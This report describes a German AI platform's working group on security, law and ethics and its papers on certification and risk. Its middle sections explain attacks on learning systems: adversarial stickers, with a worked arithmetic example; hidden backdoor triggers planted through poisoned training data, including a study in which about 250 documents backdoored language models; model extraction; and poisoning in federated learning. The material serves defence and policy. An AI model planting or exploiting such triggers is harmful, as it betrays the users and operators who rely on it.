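# Christoph Peylo and the Plattform Lernende Systeme's Work on AI Security, Law and Ethics

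## Who Christoph Peylo is and which working group he co-led

Christoph Peylo is a computer scientist and a manager at Robert Bosch GmbH, the German engineering company. From 2017 to mid-2022 he co-led the working group on mobility and intelligent transport systems at the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence. A different working group handles the platform's work on IT security, privacy, law and ethics. In 2020 its heads were Jörn Müller-Quade, a professor of cryptography in Karlsruhe, and Jessica Heesen, who leads research on media and information ethics at the University of Tübingen.

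The two groups are easy to confuse. Peylo has spent much of his career on security and by 2024 was Bosch's Chief Cyber Security Officer. The German word *Sicherheit* also covers both protection against attackers and accident prevention, which was a significant concern of the mobility group.

### The platform

The name means "Learning Systems Platform". The platform's early flyer *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Wohl der Gesellschaft gestalten* (2018) defines a learning system as a machine, robot or piece of software that carries out an abstractly described task on its own, using what it has learned from data, without anyone having programmed each step. The programmer writes the method of learning. Some of these systems keep learning once they are in use, so a system may behave differently a year after its sale than it did in the maker's tests. Much of the security group's legal work starts from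 that possibility.

The Federal Ministry of Education and Research founded the platform in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, and the Hightech-Forum's panel on autonomous systems. The Hightech-Forum advised the federal government on innovation. According to the flyer, the platform was meant to shape learning systems for a good, just and responsible life in society, encourage public discussion and act as an independent broker between different points of view. It was also meant to position Germany as a leading supplier of the technology.

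These purposes can conflict, because a country that wants to sell AI has a reason to regulate its makers lightly. The platform's answer has been that trust helps sell AI. Tanja Rückert, then head of Bosch's building-technology division, argued in an interview for the platform's December 2020 progress report, *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Nutzen der Gesellschaft gestalten*, that high standards of data protection could become a worldwide mark of quality for German AI, so long as regulation did not go too far. By the time of the next progress report, *Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum*, which covers changes up to January 2023, the word "trustworthy" had been added to the stated aim, which was now for Germany to become a leading supplier of trustworthy AI.

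A steering committee chaired by the research minister and the president of acatech sets the platform's direction. The ministry appoints its members. In December 2020 it had fourteen members, including the two chairs. They came from research bodies such as the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft and from companies such as SAP, Infineon and Continental. Rückert, a manager at Bosch, held a seat for the company during part of the time Peylo co-led a working group.

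Seven working groups under the committee do most of the platform's work. Four of them cover questions that arise wherever learning systems are used: technology and data science; work, training and how people and machines interact; business models; and IT security, privacy, law and ethics, which is the security group's field. The other three each study an area of use. One covers mobility, another covers health and care, and the third began with hostile environments such as the deep sea and disaster zones before turning to robots that learn. The members are unpaid and come from universities, companies, public authorities, trade unions and other civil-society organisations. An office at acatech in Munich, which had the equivalent of seven full-time posts in 2020, coordinates the groups.

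The platform has no power to make rules. Its groups write white papers, guides, roadmaps and scenarios of future use, and make recommendations to legislators, companies and researchers. It does have access to the minister who co-chairs its steering committee. She reads the results, and at the 2019 annual conference the heads of the groups handed her their new publications in person. The platform's progress reports are a poor source for judging how much of its advice was followed, because the platform wrote them itself.

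### What the security group covers

The security group, also called working group 3, has two halves. The first deals with IT security and privacy, the second with law and ethics.

Security is protection against deliberate attack, such as someone manipulating the camera image that a car relies on or stealing the patient records from which a hospital's software has learned. Safety is the absence of harm when no attacker is involved, both in normal use and when something fails. The later progress report of the Plattform Lernende Systeme uses the English word "safety" to mark the difference. According to the report, the group's task covers both the protection of AI systems against attack and misuse, whether by states, companies or private persons, and their safe use for the good of society.

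The Plattform Lernende Systeme's web page *IT Security* explains why the two belong together. More connected systems have more interfaces, and an attacker may try any of them. A system that interacts directly with people, such as a care robot or a driver assistance system, must also do no harm in situations its developers did not anticipate, and people must be able to take back control of it. The page uses the term "resilience" for the quality that serves both aims, which is the ability to keep essential services running when a component fails or a massive disruption comes from outside. An electricity supplier, for example, needs resilience against both hackers and storms.

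The first half of the group works on four questions. The first two are how AI can protect IT systems and what new threats arise when attackers use AI themselves. The third is what can happen when someone attacks an AI system and how its operators can protect it. The fourth is how AI applications can use personal data more flexibly while people keep their right to informational self-determination, which in German law is the right to decide what happens to information about oneself.

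The second half of the group begins with liability. Laws address persons, either human beings or legal persons such as companies. A learning system is neither, so when one does damage, a court must look for a person behind it. The Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Law and Ethics* points out that it is not always possible to trace a malfunction back to a human act, because such a system also acquires knowledge while in operation. The same half of the group asks how developers can build systems that respect autonomy and basic rights, and how to define fairness formally when a system may discriminate without its developers intending it. It also asks whether a right to own data makes sense and what say society should have in how these systems are used. The current description of the group, the Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 3*, adds the limits of permissible surveillance and the place of human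 responsibility in highly autonomous systems.

The group's membership was as broad as its remit. In December 2020 the first half had thirteen members besides the group's heads, including Werner Schindler of the Federal Office for Information Security, Marit Hansen of the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein, and people from Infineon and Deutsche Telekom. The second half had eighteen, mostly professors of law, philosophy and related subjects, plus members from an insurance company and the German trade union confederation. Neither half had a member from Bosch.

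### Peylo's career

Peylo studied computer science, computational linguistics and artificial intelligence and took his doctorate in AI. After several software jobs, from engineer to managing director, he joined Deutsche Telekom in 2006. He worked at Deutsche Telekom Laboratories, its research unit in Berlin, and at T-Systems, the company's IT subsidiary. The fullest short account of his career after his studies is IAPP's *Christoph Peylo*, a speaker's biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. He spoke at the association's 2024 conference on AI governance.

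In those years, well before the platform existed, he also gained practical experience of IT security by running a Telekom start-up that developed a secure mobile phone. The phone used a bare-metal hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and separates the systems above it, so that an intruder who gets into one does not automatically get into another.

In 2017 he moved to Bosch to set up the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, the company's AI research unit, which by 2020 had sites in Palo Alto, Bangalore and Renningen, near Stuttgart. He headed it until 2021, then took charge of Digital Trust, a Bosch project on the trustworthiness of AI products. He still ran Digital Trust in 2024, when the IAPP biography listed his main post as Chief Cyber Security Officer of Robert Bosch GmbH. In that post he led a worldwide team that protects the company's infrastructure,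 products and services against attack.

According to these dates and the platform's calendar, Peylo headed Bosch's AI centre for most of his time as co-head of the mobility group, and he continued to co-head the group for about a year after he stopped heading the centre. The platform's account of his career ends at Digital Trust and does not include his later appointment to cyber security.

### Who led which group

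*Vernetzen, bewegen, transportieren* (Treugut, 2019), a press release of 6 August 2019, is the earliest dated document to name Peylo's role. In it Treugut, writing on behalf of the platform, announced the mobility group's first report and introduced Peylo as head of the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence and co-head of the mobility group, alongside Tobias Hesse of the German Aerospace Center. The progress report of December 2020 lists the same two co-heads. The later progress report dates Peylo's term from 2017 to mid-2022. Its account of the first two years is retrospective, but nothing in the other documents contradicts it.

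All of this evidence comes from the platform itself. That is hardly a weakness on a question as simple as who chaired a committee, since the office that wrote the documents also organised the meetings.

The leadership of the two groups developed as follows.

| Date | Security group | Mobility group |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Jörn Müller-Quade and Jessica Heesen | Tobias Hesse and Christoph Peylo |
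| From mid-2022 | IT security and privacy: Müller-Quade and Detlef Houdeau. Law and ethics: Heesen and Frauke Rostalski | Hesse and Claus Bahlmann |
| Current web pages (undated) | IT security and privacy: Müller-Quade and Peter Rost. Law and ethics: Christoph Bieber and Anne Lauber-Rönsberg | Hesse and Bahlmann |

Until 2022 one pair led the whole security group. Since then each half has had its own pair, and Müller-Quade is the only person who has been a leader throughout. Most of the new leaders had been ordinary members first. Houdeau, Rost and Bieber are listed as members of the security group in 2020, and Bahlmann, who works on AI for railways at Siemens Mobility, is listed in the mobility group that year. Rostalski, a professor of criminal law in Cologne and a member of the German Ethics Council, is an exception. The Plattform Lernende Systeme's web page *Mobility* lists the mobility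 group's current heads.

Peylo could have contributed to the security group without leading it, but the membership lists and progress reports show no role for him there at any time. He is not in the membership list of December 2020, the one in the later progress report, or the current one, which is weaker evidence because the Plattform Lernende Systeme describes it as an excerpt. He is also not among the people thanked in the two progress reports for supporting the working groups in general.

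Peylo's mobility group worked on topics close to those of the platform's group on security, law and ethics. Its 2019 report listed safety in intelligent transport systems as one of five areas for action, and one of its standing questions was how to safeguard and test learning systems in transport. In December 2020 it was looking at rare traffic situations that highly automated cars meet on the road but their developers did not foresee, and at how manufacturers might share what their vehicles learn from them. In June 2021 the two groups published a joint white paper on data management and data security in AI-based travel assistants.

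Peylo's term ended in mid-2022, when a new funding period began and new heads also took over in the groups on technology, business models and robotics. Three of those who stepped down, Katharina Morik, Volker Markl and Wolfgang Faisst, stayed on as ordinary members of their groups. The mobility group's list after the change does not include Peylo, although it includes another Bosch employee, Michael Fausten. The progress report of the Plattform Lernende Systeme records that Bahlmann took over as co-head but gives no reason for Peylo's departure.

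## The security group on attacks against machine learning, from 2019

*Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit* (April 2019) takes up three of the security group's questions: how AI helps defenders, how it helps attackers, and how attackers can target the AI itself. Müller-Quade wrote it with seven other members, but Peylo was not a co-author.

### How AI helps defenders

An intrusion detection system monitors network activity and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It can compare each event with a database of signatures, the patterns that known attacks leave behind. This method is quick, but it misses unrecorded attacks, and someone has to update the database by hand. Alternatively, the system can look for departures from normal operation, such as an unusual number of requests for a web page. Machine learning helps most with this second method, because a learning system can build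 its model of normal activity from the network's own traffic and keep adjusting it.

The number of warnings is another reason to automate. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security alone sent about 16 million warning e-mails in 2018. Software that ranks warnings by urgency lets the few available specialists focus on the serious ones. Müller-Quade and his co-authors also describe programs that check a person's identity by voice, face or typing rhythm.

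The group was more cautious about letting software respond to an attack. In 2019 the tools followed playbooks, instructions that people had entered by hand, for instance to lock a mobile phone after too many failed logins. The group thought a system might one day learn from what specialists do and suggest the same response in similar cases.

The group's main reservation was that such software can tell normal from abnormal but not harmless from malicious. It can flag a backup that runs at an odd hour and miss an intruder who copies an employee's habits. A human analyst therefore has to decide, but may simply trust the machine when the situation is complicated. The group accepted AI as short-term relief for the shortage of security specialists, but did not think companies could save money for long by doing without them.

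### Why attackers start ahead

An attacker needs only one weak point, which may lie in a single line of code, while the defender has to close every known gap and guard against unknown ones, many of them in components from other suppliers. Companies often fix gaps late because they test each update first and then wait for a maintenance window. Gaps in some old industrial machines are permanent because the machines cannot be updated.

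Defenders in Germany must follow data protection law and German and European security rules, while an attacker on another continent can ignore them.

Access to tools is also unequal. Anyone can buy security products, so attackers can test their malware against them in a laboratory until it gets through. Defenders who want to study malware may find it for sale only on the darknet, where buying it may be illegal. Attackers also often have more money than the small companies they attack.

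Müller-Quade and his co-authors left open whether AI would widen the gap. It seems most likely to do so through unequal access to tools, because each time a security product blocks malware or lets it through, the attacker gains an example that a program can learn from.

### AI in the hands of attackers

Spear phishing is fraud by a message tailored to one person. It works better than a mass mailing, but the attacker has to find out where the victim works and whom they trust. AI can gather this information from the web and help write the message. *The race in IT security* (2019), acatech's press release on the white paper, warned that such deception could easily become a mass phenomenon.

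The white paper describes other gains of this kind. Fuzzing finds faults by feeding a program large amounts of random input. It is hard to choose inputs that reach much of the code, but a learning system could vary them and keep those that reach the most. Another program could read the public descriptions of newly found flaws and search websites for those flaws before the owners fix them. Malware could learn what traffic a detection system treats as legitimate and hide its own activity in such traffic.

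Even so, the group judged that attackers still lagged behind legitimate developers in making widespread use of AI, because AI-based cyberattacks required computing power, large data sets and expertise. At the time, probably only states and well-funded criminal organisations had systems built specially for crime. The group gave no count of attacks to support this judgement. It also noted that other people could often reproduce a new algorithm within weeks and that many researchers published their source code, which could help attackers catch up.

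The cost argument is much weaker now that developers publish capable models anyone can download. An attacker no longer needs the data and computing power to train one.

The 2019 judgement was explicitly about the situation at the time, so this does not show that it was wrong. The white paper's scenarios depend less on when they were written, because most of them were familiar techniques that AI would speed up.

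### Three ways to attack a learning system

In 2019, researchers had been studying attacks on learning systems themselves for only a few years. Müller-Quade and his co-authors distinguish attacks that manipulate the inputs a trained system uses to make predictions, tamper with the data it learns from, or extract private information it has absorbed.

**False inputs at prediction.** The white paper's example is a stop sign with stickers on it, which a vehicle's learning system no longer recognised as a stop sign. A simple classifier shows how a small change can have such an effect. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 1,000 points in a picture by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, then adds up the results. A total above zero means "stop sign", and a certain picture scores +5.

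An attacker who knows the weights lowers the brightness by 0.06 wherever the weight is positive and raises it by 0.06 wherever the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006. A thousand changes lower it by 6, from +5 to −1, so the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1, a person might not notice changes of 0.06.

Random noise of the same size would have little effect, because about half the changes would raise the score and half would lower it. The typical net effect would be about 0.006 × √1000, or 0.19. A system can therefore pass tests with a dirty lens or in poor light and still fail against an attacker. Stickers change a few points a lot instead of changing every point slightly, but the total effect can be the same. If 60 points each move by a full 1 in the harmful direction, the score also falls by 6. Neural networks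 are more complicated than this classifier, but many of them respond to small changes in much the same way.

**Manipulated training data.** An attacker can add examples in which a particular mark always goes with a wrong answer. The system learns the connection and works normally until the mark appears. The white paper's example is a hidden trigger, or backdoor, that makes a neural network steer a vehicle wrongly in special situations. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor, because the testers do not know what to show the system. Checking a data set with millions of examples is also hard, according to the white paper.

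Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that very large data sets did not protect language models by diluting the poison. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The trigger in the main experiments only made the models produce gibberish, and more harmful behaviour or much larger models might require more documents. Still, a few hundred documents are far easier to plant than a fixed percentage of the internet, and the white paper's concern about unchecked data looks better founded now than in 2019.

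An attacker may be able to extract private data from a system that has learned from patient records. The white paper's example is a model that calculates drug doses, from which an attacker could infer patients' genetic traits without breaking into the database. Someone who knows a patient's dose and ordinary details such as age can try each possible genetic variant in the model and see which one best fits the dose. With enough well-chosen queries, an attacker can also reconstruct the model.

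### The defences and their limits

The paper lists four lines of research to counter these attacks. The first is hardening systems against manipulated inputs. The second is testing them on unusual cases, with software that generates odd inputs automatically, instead of checking only that they work in normal use. The third is privacy-preserving learning, which weakens the link between a system's answers and the individual records it learned from. The fourth is explainability, which aims to show why a system gave a particular answer and may help people notice that it relied on a sticker or a hidden mark.

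None of this technology was finished. On the state of hardening, the group cites a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that is best known for defeating a defence that had looked strong. The group's first goal for this research was the modest one of making machines as hard to deceive as people, who also fall for false information.

They therefore also wanted AI systems to have a technical fallback for use after a malfunction or an attack, or when the system itself behaves dangerously. In a car, this might be a simpler program that stops the vehicle. A fallback can help even if nobody foresaw the particular attack. But something has to trigger it, and a classifier that has missed a stop sign gives no indication that anything is wrong.

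In the 2019 press release, Müller-Quade said that AI was starting a "new race between attackers and defenders" and that IT specialists needed training to stay a step ahead. By December 2020, in a statement for the progress report of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, he was arguing for systematic engineering instead of an arms race in response to AI-assisted attacks. His model was his own field, cryptography, where researchers define a security goal, state their assumptions and prove that any successful attacker must have violated one of them.

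The classifier above shows what this could mean for a learning system. If an attacker can shift each input by less than 0.05, the score falls by less than 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5, so a picture that scored +5 stays above zero. The goal is that the answer does not change, the assumption is that each shift stays below 0.05, and the arithmetic is the proof. The stickers still succeed because they exceed that limit, but the engineer knows in advance how large a shift the system is protected against.

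Stating the goal for a whole task is much harder. Nobody can define what a stop sign looks like in every street and every kind of weather as exactly as a cryptographer can define what it means for a message to remain secret. Müller-Quade recommended the approach "wherever possible", which is a large qualification for systems that learn from examples.

### Cancer treatment

In April 2020 the group applied its analysis to hospitals, with help from the platform's health group. *Sichere KI-Systeme für die Medizin*, by Müller-Quade and co-authors, follows an invented patient, Anton Merk, who develops lung cancer in 2024 at 65. One AI system assesses his records and recommends a check-up, another evaluates his CT scans, a third assists the surgeons and a fourth works out a combination of drugs for his chemotherapy. In the press release on the paper, *Patientendaten schützen, Diagnosen verbessern*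 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2020), Müller-Quade called data the Achilles heel of such systems.

The paper covers motives well, a subject the 2019 white paper largely passed over. The person who manipulates training data need not be a hacker, and might want the system to recommend the most expensive drug or to agree with a particular research group's published results. An employee of the operator could enter false records. A hospital could also withhold some of its records, which is harder to detect than forgery because the remaining records are all genuine.

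The group proposes a simple check, which is to compare the number of new records for a disease with health statistics on roughly how many people fall ill with it in a given period. If the numbers do not roughly match, a source may have stopped supplying data. Doctors would also have to identify themselves with a professional card and a PIN to add data, and each institution would document how it had chosen its records. Independent experts would check samples of the system's recommendations, at first once a year.

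An attacker can also steal information about a model or its training data. The attacker can find out whether a certain person's data were in the training set, which may itself reveal an illness. Or the attacker can send the model many chosen questions, learn where its answers change and work out its parameters. This is one way to get the weights that the attacker needed in the stop-sign example. Müller-Quade and his co-authors wrote that no effective protection against such theft existed in 2020, though an operator might notice a suspicious pattern of questions.

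Some of the dangers require no attacker. When a patient is found to have lung cancer, the imagined system recommends an MRI scan to look for further tumours. This is right for most patients but wrong for those with large tattoos in certain pigments, which can burn the skin in the scanner. If nobody recorded the tattoos, the system cannot make an exception for these patients. Doctors also cannot rely on how confident a system appears, because two neural networks built for the same task may give contradictory answers with high confidence.

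For these reasons the paper insists that doctors make the final decision and treat the system's recommendation as one opinion among several. This is sensible, but it depends on doctors resisting the blind trust that the 2019 white paper warned of in security analysts. The paper also calls for neutral bodies, appointed by the state, to manage the systems and their data, certify the systems and, in serious cases, forbid their use at once. In the English summary, *Secure and safe AI Systems in Medicine*, Müller-Quade adds that these bodies should not be able to enter or change data, since they might have economic interests. The idea of a fallback returns in a narrower form, as a reduced mode that keeps the main functions of a patient's electronic health card available, for example when the patient has forgotten the PIN.

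### Data protection

The risk of extraction is a reason to collect less patient data, but a system trained on few cases of a rare disease will not learn to recognise it. The medical paper had already explored ways for hospitals to pool their data without revealing them. Müller-Quade, Houdeau and seven co-authors, among them the data protection official Marit Hansen, discussed the conflict at length in *Datenschatz für KI nutzen, Datenschutz mit KI wahren* (October 2023).

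They argue that companies hold back from AI mainly because they do not know how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, and less because of the rules themselves. A company must tell people why it is collecting their data, yet developers often discover a use for data only later. They may then use it without new consent only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, which is often unclear. Fines for some violations run up to 20 million euros or four per cent of worldwide turnover. In a survey cited in the paper, half the companies named data protection requirements as a major obstacle to using AI. Companies have an interest in saying so, and the paper's list of specific unanswered questions is better evidence than the survey.

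Much of the paper assesses techniques that might ease the conflict, and none of them comes free:

- **Differential privacy** adds random noise to data, so that overall statistics remain usable but nobody can pick out one person. It makes results less accurate, above all with small data sets. Each use also spends part of a "privacy budget", a limit on the total information given away, which operators can easily exceed in practice.
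- **Homomorphic encryption** allows a computer to calculate with data that remain encrypted throughout. The computing load makes it impractical for training deep neural networks.
- **Federated learning** leaves the data where they are. A central server sends the model to phones or hospitals, each of which trains it on its own records and returns only the changed weights. The server then combines them.

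Müller-Quade and Houdeau consider distributed methods such as federated learning the most suitable for use on a large scale. But these methods also let an attacker who controls one of the participating devices plant a hidden trigger in the shared model, by training on poisoned data or sending back poisoned weights. The server, by design, cannot inspect the training records, so it cannot check them for poisoned data. The 2019 white paper had listed privacy and resistance to manipulation as parallel lines of research, but in federated learning, improving one can weaken the other.

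The paper's preferred remedy is to combine federated learning with differential privacy and run both inside a protected area of a chip that outsiders cannot read. Users must then trust the chip's maker. In one of the paper's fictional cases, a health company called vAItality has to choose among the options. Too much noise would make its product too inaccurate to be worth selling, while federated learning alone would leave a risk of attack. The combination slightly reduces accuracy but protects the exchange of weights.

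Technical protection is of limited use to a company if no court or regulator recognises it. The paper therefore recommends certified standards for anonymisation, so that the law presumes data to be anonymous once a company has met them. It also proposes an exception in data protection law for uses in the public interest, under strict security and access controls.

The second proposal is more contentious. The paper defines the public interest broadly enough to include the work of private companies, provided that private gain is not their only motive, a condition most companies would claim to meet. It acknowledges the danger with the example of Google Books, which opened up access to knowledge but could also give one company a monopoly over it. The paper calls for clear criteria to weigh such side effects but does not supply them.

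## The security group on certification, risk levels and accountability, from 2020

The hospital paper of April 2020 called for neutral bodies to certify medical AI but said little about how certification should work. That month the security group and the platform's working group on technology and data science took up that question for AI in general. *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (Heesen 2020), a short discussion paper, set out the benefits and problems of certification. In November Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel followed it with a longer white paper of the same title, which tried to answer the questions the first had left open. Stefan Wrobel heads a Fraunhofer institute for data analysis. Members of all the platform's working groups took part in the white paper, and Peylo is one of its authors.

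### What a certificate would cover

In certification, an independent body confirms, usually for a limited time, that something meets given standards. This is stricter than a maker's check of its own product or a customer's check of a supplier. The certifier needs accreditation, which in Germany comes from the national accreditation body or, for some official tasks, from an authority such as the Federal Office for Information Security.

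Buyers can rarely judge complicated software for themselves, and learning systems make this harder. Their results rest on statistical correlations, so some will be wrong even when nothing has malfunctioned. A system that has stopped learning can also get worse, because its surroundings change or its sensors wear out.

The white paper recommends certifying the product, or the product together with the process that produced it. A product test covers the algorithm, the data and the system's effects, while a process test covers how a company develops, introduces and maintains its systems. Bosch, SAP and Deutsche Telekom already had voluntary codes for AI, and the paper calls for standards that outsiders could use to check such internal rules. According to the paper, certifying the training data is not enough, since developers can build a poor system from good data.

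Every certified system would have to meet six minimum criteria:

- transparency, traceability, verifiability and clear responsibility;
- functional safety, including product safety and reliability;
- avoidance of unintended effects on other systems, people and the environment;
- justice, in the sense of equality and freedom from discrimination;
- protection of privacy and personality;
- self-determination, which includes knowing that an AI system is in use and what part people play in the decision.

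Makers could earn a "certification plus" by also meeting voluntary criteria for open interfaces, human-centred and user-friendly design, sustainability, and clear labelling and limitation of what the system can do.

The division is odd in places. The voluntary items include giving a person the information needed to take over from the system and having the maker mark the system's limits. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties according to risk, makes both compulsory for high-risk systems. IT security, the group's own subject, gets a single question under safety, about whether the product is secure.

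Some of the questions are also harder than they look. One asks whether predictions are "well calibrated", meaning that an outcome predicted with a certain probability for a group should occur in about that share of the group. Suppose a lender's system sorts two groups of 100 people into a risky class and a safe class. In both groups, 60 per cent of the risky class and 10 per cent of the safe class default, as predicted, so the system is well calibrated for both. In group A, it puts 50 people in each class. Of these, 20 in the risky class and 45 in the safe class repay, so the system misjudges 20 of 65 reliable borrowers, or 31 per cent. In group B, it puts only 20 people in the risky class and misjudges 8 of 80 reliable borrowers, or 10 per cent. A certifier who asks only about calibration would pass this system, although it is about three times as likely to misjudge a reliable borrower in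 group A as in group B.

### Who would do the checking

Heesen and colleagues wanted the check to be stricter for systems with higher criticality, which is roughly how much harm a system could do in a given use. Their examples can be compared with the AI Act. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

| Use | White paper of 2020 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
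| Spam filter | No check, or a voluntary one | No special duties |
| Allocation of university places | Certificate from an accredited body | High risk; the provider checks its own system |
| Credit scoring by companies with great market power | Certificate from a public authority | High risk; the provider checks its own system |
| Self-driving car in road traffic | Official approval | Approval mainly under vehicle law |
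| Remote biometric identification | Possible ban or restriction | Ban on live use by police in public places, with narrow exceptions; other uses mostly high risk |

For university places and credit, the white paper called for more than the law now requires. The Act relies on the provider's own assessment, backed by later inspections and fines. This is cheaper, but it is not certification in the group's sense, because no independent body checks the system before people depend on it.

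Either kind of check requires standards, but in 2020 hardly any AI standards were specific enough to certify against, and existing testing bodies often lacked the tools and expertise. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A company that follows them is presumed to have met the law. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the standards were late. Under its proposal, the duties would apply no later than December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

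### Systems that keep learning

A certificate describes a system as it was on the day of the test, so the white paper proposes regular inspections for systems that keep learning, like those for cars in Germany. Products would first be certified before going on sale. Particularly critical systems would be certified again when they enter service, and then at fixed intervals. The intervals could be lengthened if there were no irregularities, or if the maker could prove that further learning cannot make the system less safe. A recall would always require a new certificate.

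Inspectors could "freeze" an old version of the system and compare it with the current one to find out what had changed. If a maker replaced one part, such as a car's lane-keeping assistant, inspectors might test that part alone, provided they also considered how it works with the rest.

This plan is workable but has a gap. A system that learns harmful behaviour the day after a yearly inspection can continue it for almost twelve months. Comparing the system with a frozen version also reveals only the differences that the inspectors' test cases happen to bring out. It is therefore surprising that the paper would allow repeat tests to be less thorough than first ones, and perhaps to rely on benchmarks supplied by the maker. A system that has changed in unplanned ways may need more thorough testing than it did the first time.

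The AI Act instead requires the provider to describe in advance which changes further learning may bring. Only substantial changes outside those limits require a new assessment. The provider must also monitor the system in use, which covers the months between inspections. The advance description is the weak point, because it is hard to set limits for behaviour that one cannot predict.

### The cost to small companies

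The discussion paper already raises the objection that certification slows innovation. Heesen and her co-authors point out that much of the cost is fixed, so it weighs most on start-ups and small firms. A certificate that costs 100,000 euros adds one euro per unit for a company that sells 100,000 units, but 100 euros per unit for one that sells 1,000. Uncertified products might reach the market sooner, cost less and still be good, and nobody knew whether customers would pay more for certified ones. According to the white paper, the cost of certification sometimes discourages makers from improving even conventional software.

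The authors respond by proposing less certification. Most AI systems would need no certificate, existing standards would be used where they already apply, and makers could reuse certificates for parts of a system. This would spare the developer of a spam filter, but it would do much less for a start-up whose only product assesses creditworthiness, because that company would face the full cost of certification from its first sale. The authors also suggest public money for pilot tests and test sites, which would help such a company more directly than the grading does.

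### The ethics guide

The group's ethics guide, also from 2020, was meant for people who have to make decisions long before certification. Its central values, according to acatech's *Ethics Briefing*, are self-determination, justice, and the protection of privacy and personality. From these it derives criteria for developers, providers, users and the people a system affects. Heesen's rule of thumb in acatech's *Develop and apply AI responsibly* is that the higher a system's risks, the more weight ethical principles should carry during development.

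The certification white paper drew on the guide for its test questions, which turn values into things a developer can check. For self-determination, the developer can check whether the user knows that an AI system is involved. For privacy, the developer can check whether the company collects data sparingly and for a stated purpose, and whether it trains the system on anonymised or pseudonymised records where possible. For justice, the developer can check whether the input data contain characteristics that count as discriminatory.

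The advice to people affected by AI is the weakest part. The English summary, *Ethics Briefing* (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2020), suggests that they ask for information, give data only to reputable providers and, if possible, withhold data that could lead to discrimination. Someone applying for a loan can hardly withhold their address or income. Asking for information achieves little unless somebody has to answer. The AI Act creates that duty in some cases by letting people demand an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them.

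### How to measure criticality

In April 2021 the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel responded that November with *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, a detailed account of how to decide which systems need regulation. Peylo was not a co-author this time.

They assess a system in its particular use along two dimensions. The first is the possibility and extent of harm to human life and other important legal interests. It depends on how severe the material or immaterial harm to individuals or society would be, and on how likely that harm is. The likelihood depends on how widely and how often people use the system, how long a dangerous situation lasts, and how well someone can control it. Control is harder when the system is connected to others that may pass an error on.

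The second dimension is the individual's freedom of action. The authors took four criteria from the Commission's draft: how dependent people are on the result, how vulnerable they are, whether the result can be reversed, and what legal remedies exist. They added three of their own: whether people can opt out or change the settings, whether they know enough to make a real decision, and whether the market offers alternatives. Criticality rises with possible harm and falls with freedom of action.

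One of the paper's examples is a refrigerator that learns what a household eats and orders more. A mistake costs a few euros, though the record of purchases could reveal an illness. Many households might own one, and the refrigerator could repeat a wrong order until somebody notices. But the owner can cap the price or approve each order, return wrong items, or buy another refrigerator, so criticality is low. The refrigerator is also not high-risk under the AI Act, because it is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and its ordering function is not a safety component.

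If a hospital used the same software to order medicines, a missed order could endanger patients, who cannot opt out and probably do not know the software exists. The software's criticality would be much higher under the paper's criteria. It would probably still not be high-risk under the AI Act, because managing a hospital's stock is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and such software is not normally a medical device.

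The authors' main disagreement with the Commission was over how to classify risk. The Commission's draft had four classes: unacceptable risk, which was banned; high risk, with requirements to meet before sale; low risk, with transparency duties; and minimal risk, with no duties. It treated whole areas of use, such as education and border control, as high-risk, while the authors wanted to assess each case. A list can miss the hospital's software and include harmless systems, but a company can check it before starting development. An individual assessment is more accurate if it is honest, but the company that wants to sell the system has a motive to find the risk low. Under the white paper, the state makes the assessment or delegates it wherever regulation is compulsory.

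The final Act moved some way towards individual assessment. A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement, but systems that profile people are never exempt. When the Commission considers adding uses to the list, it must now also take into account how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it, which is close to what the authors had asked for. The resemblance is not evidence that their paper influenced the law. The draft also already covered part of one of their additions, since its criterion on dependence included whether people could reasonably opt out.

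The authors also wanted people to have quick and simple ways to complain once a system was in use. The final Act allows anyone to complain to a supervisory authority about a breach, but does not entitle them to compensation.

### Doubts about the measure

Heesen and colleagues set no thresholds and admit that the concept is hard to put into practice. One reason, according to Werner Damm, a co-author from Oldenburg, is that no reliable method exists for finding how often a learning system will misclassify something. Engineers often use fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. If a brake fails once in 1,000 uses and its backup fails independently at the same rate, both fail together once in a million uses. Engineers can't do this calculation for a learning system without its error rate, but the tree can still show which failures would be dangerous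 together.

The paper uses the number of users as a substitute for likelihood, but that number measures how many opportunities there are for an error, not how likely an error is each time.

Peter Dabrock, an ethicist in Erlangen and another co-author, doubts the approach itself. He argues that if both the system's learning and its context determine criticality, regulators must either track every change, which would stifle innovation, or rely on liability and consumer protection after the event. In the second case, he doubts criticality adds much beyond a first technical check. He also warns that a certificate based on it could suggest security that does not exist. That warning is sound, but liability cannot undo a death, and some way of choosing which systems to examine first seems better than none.

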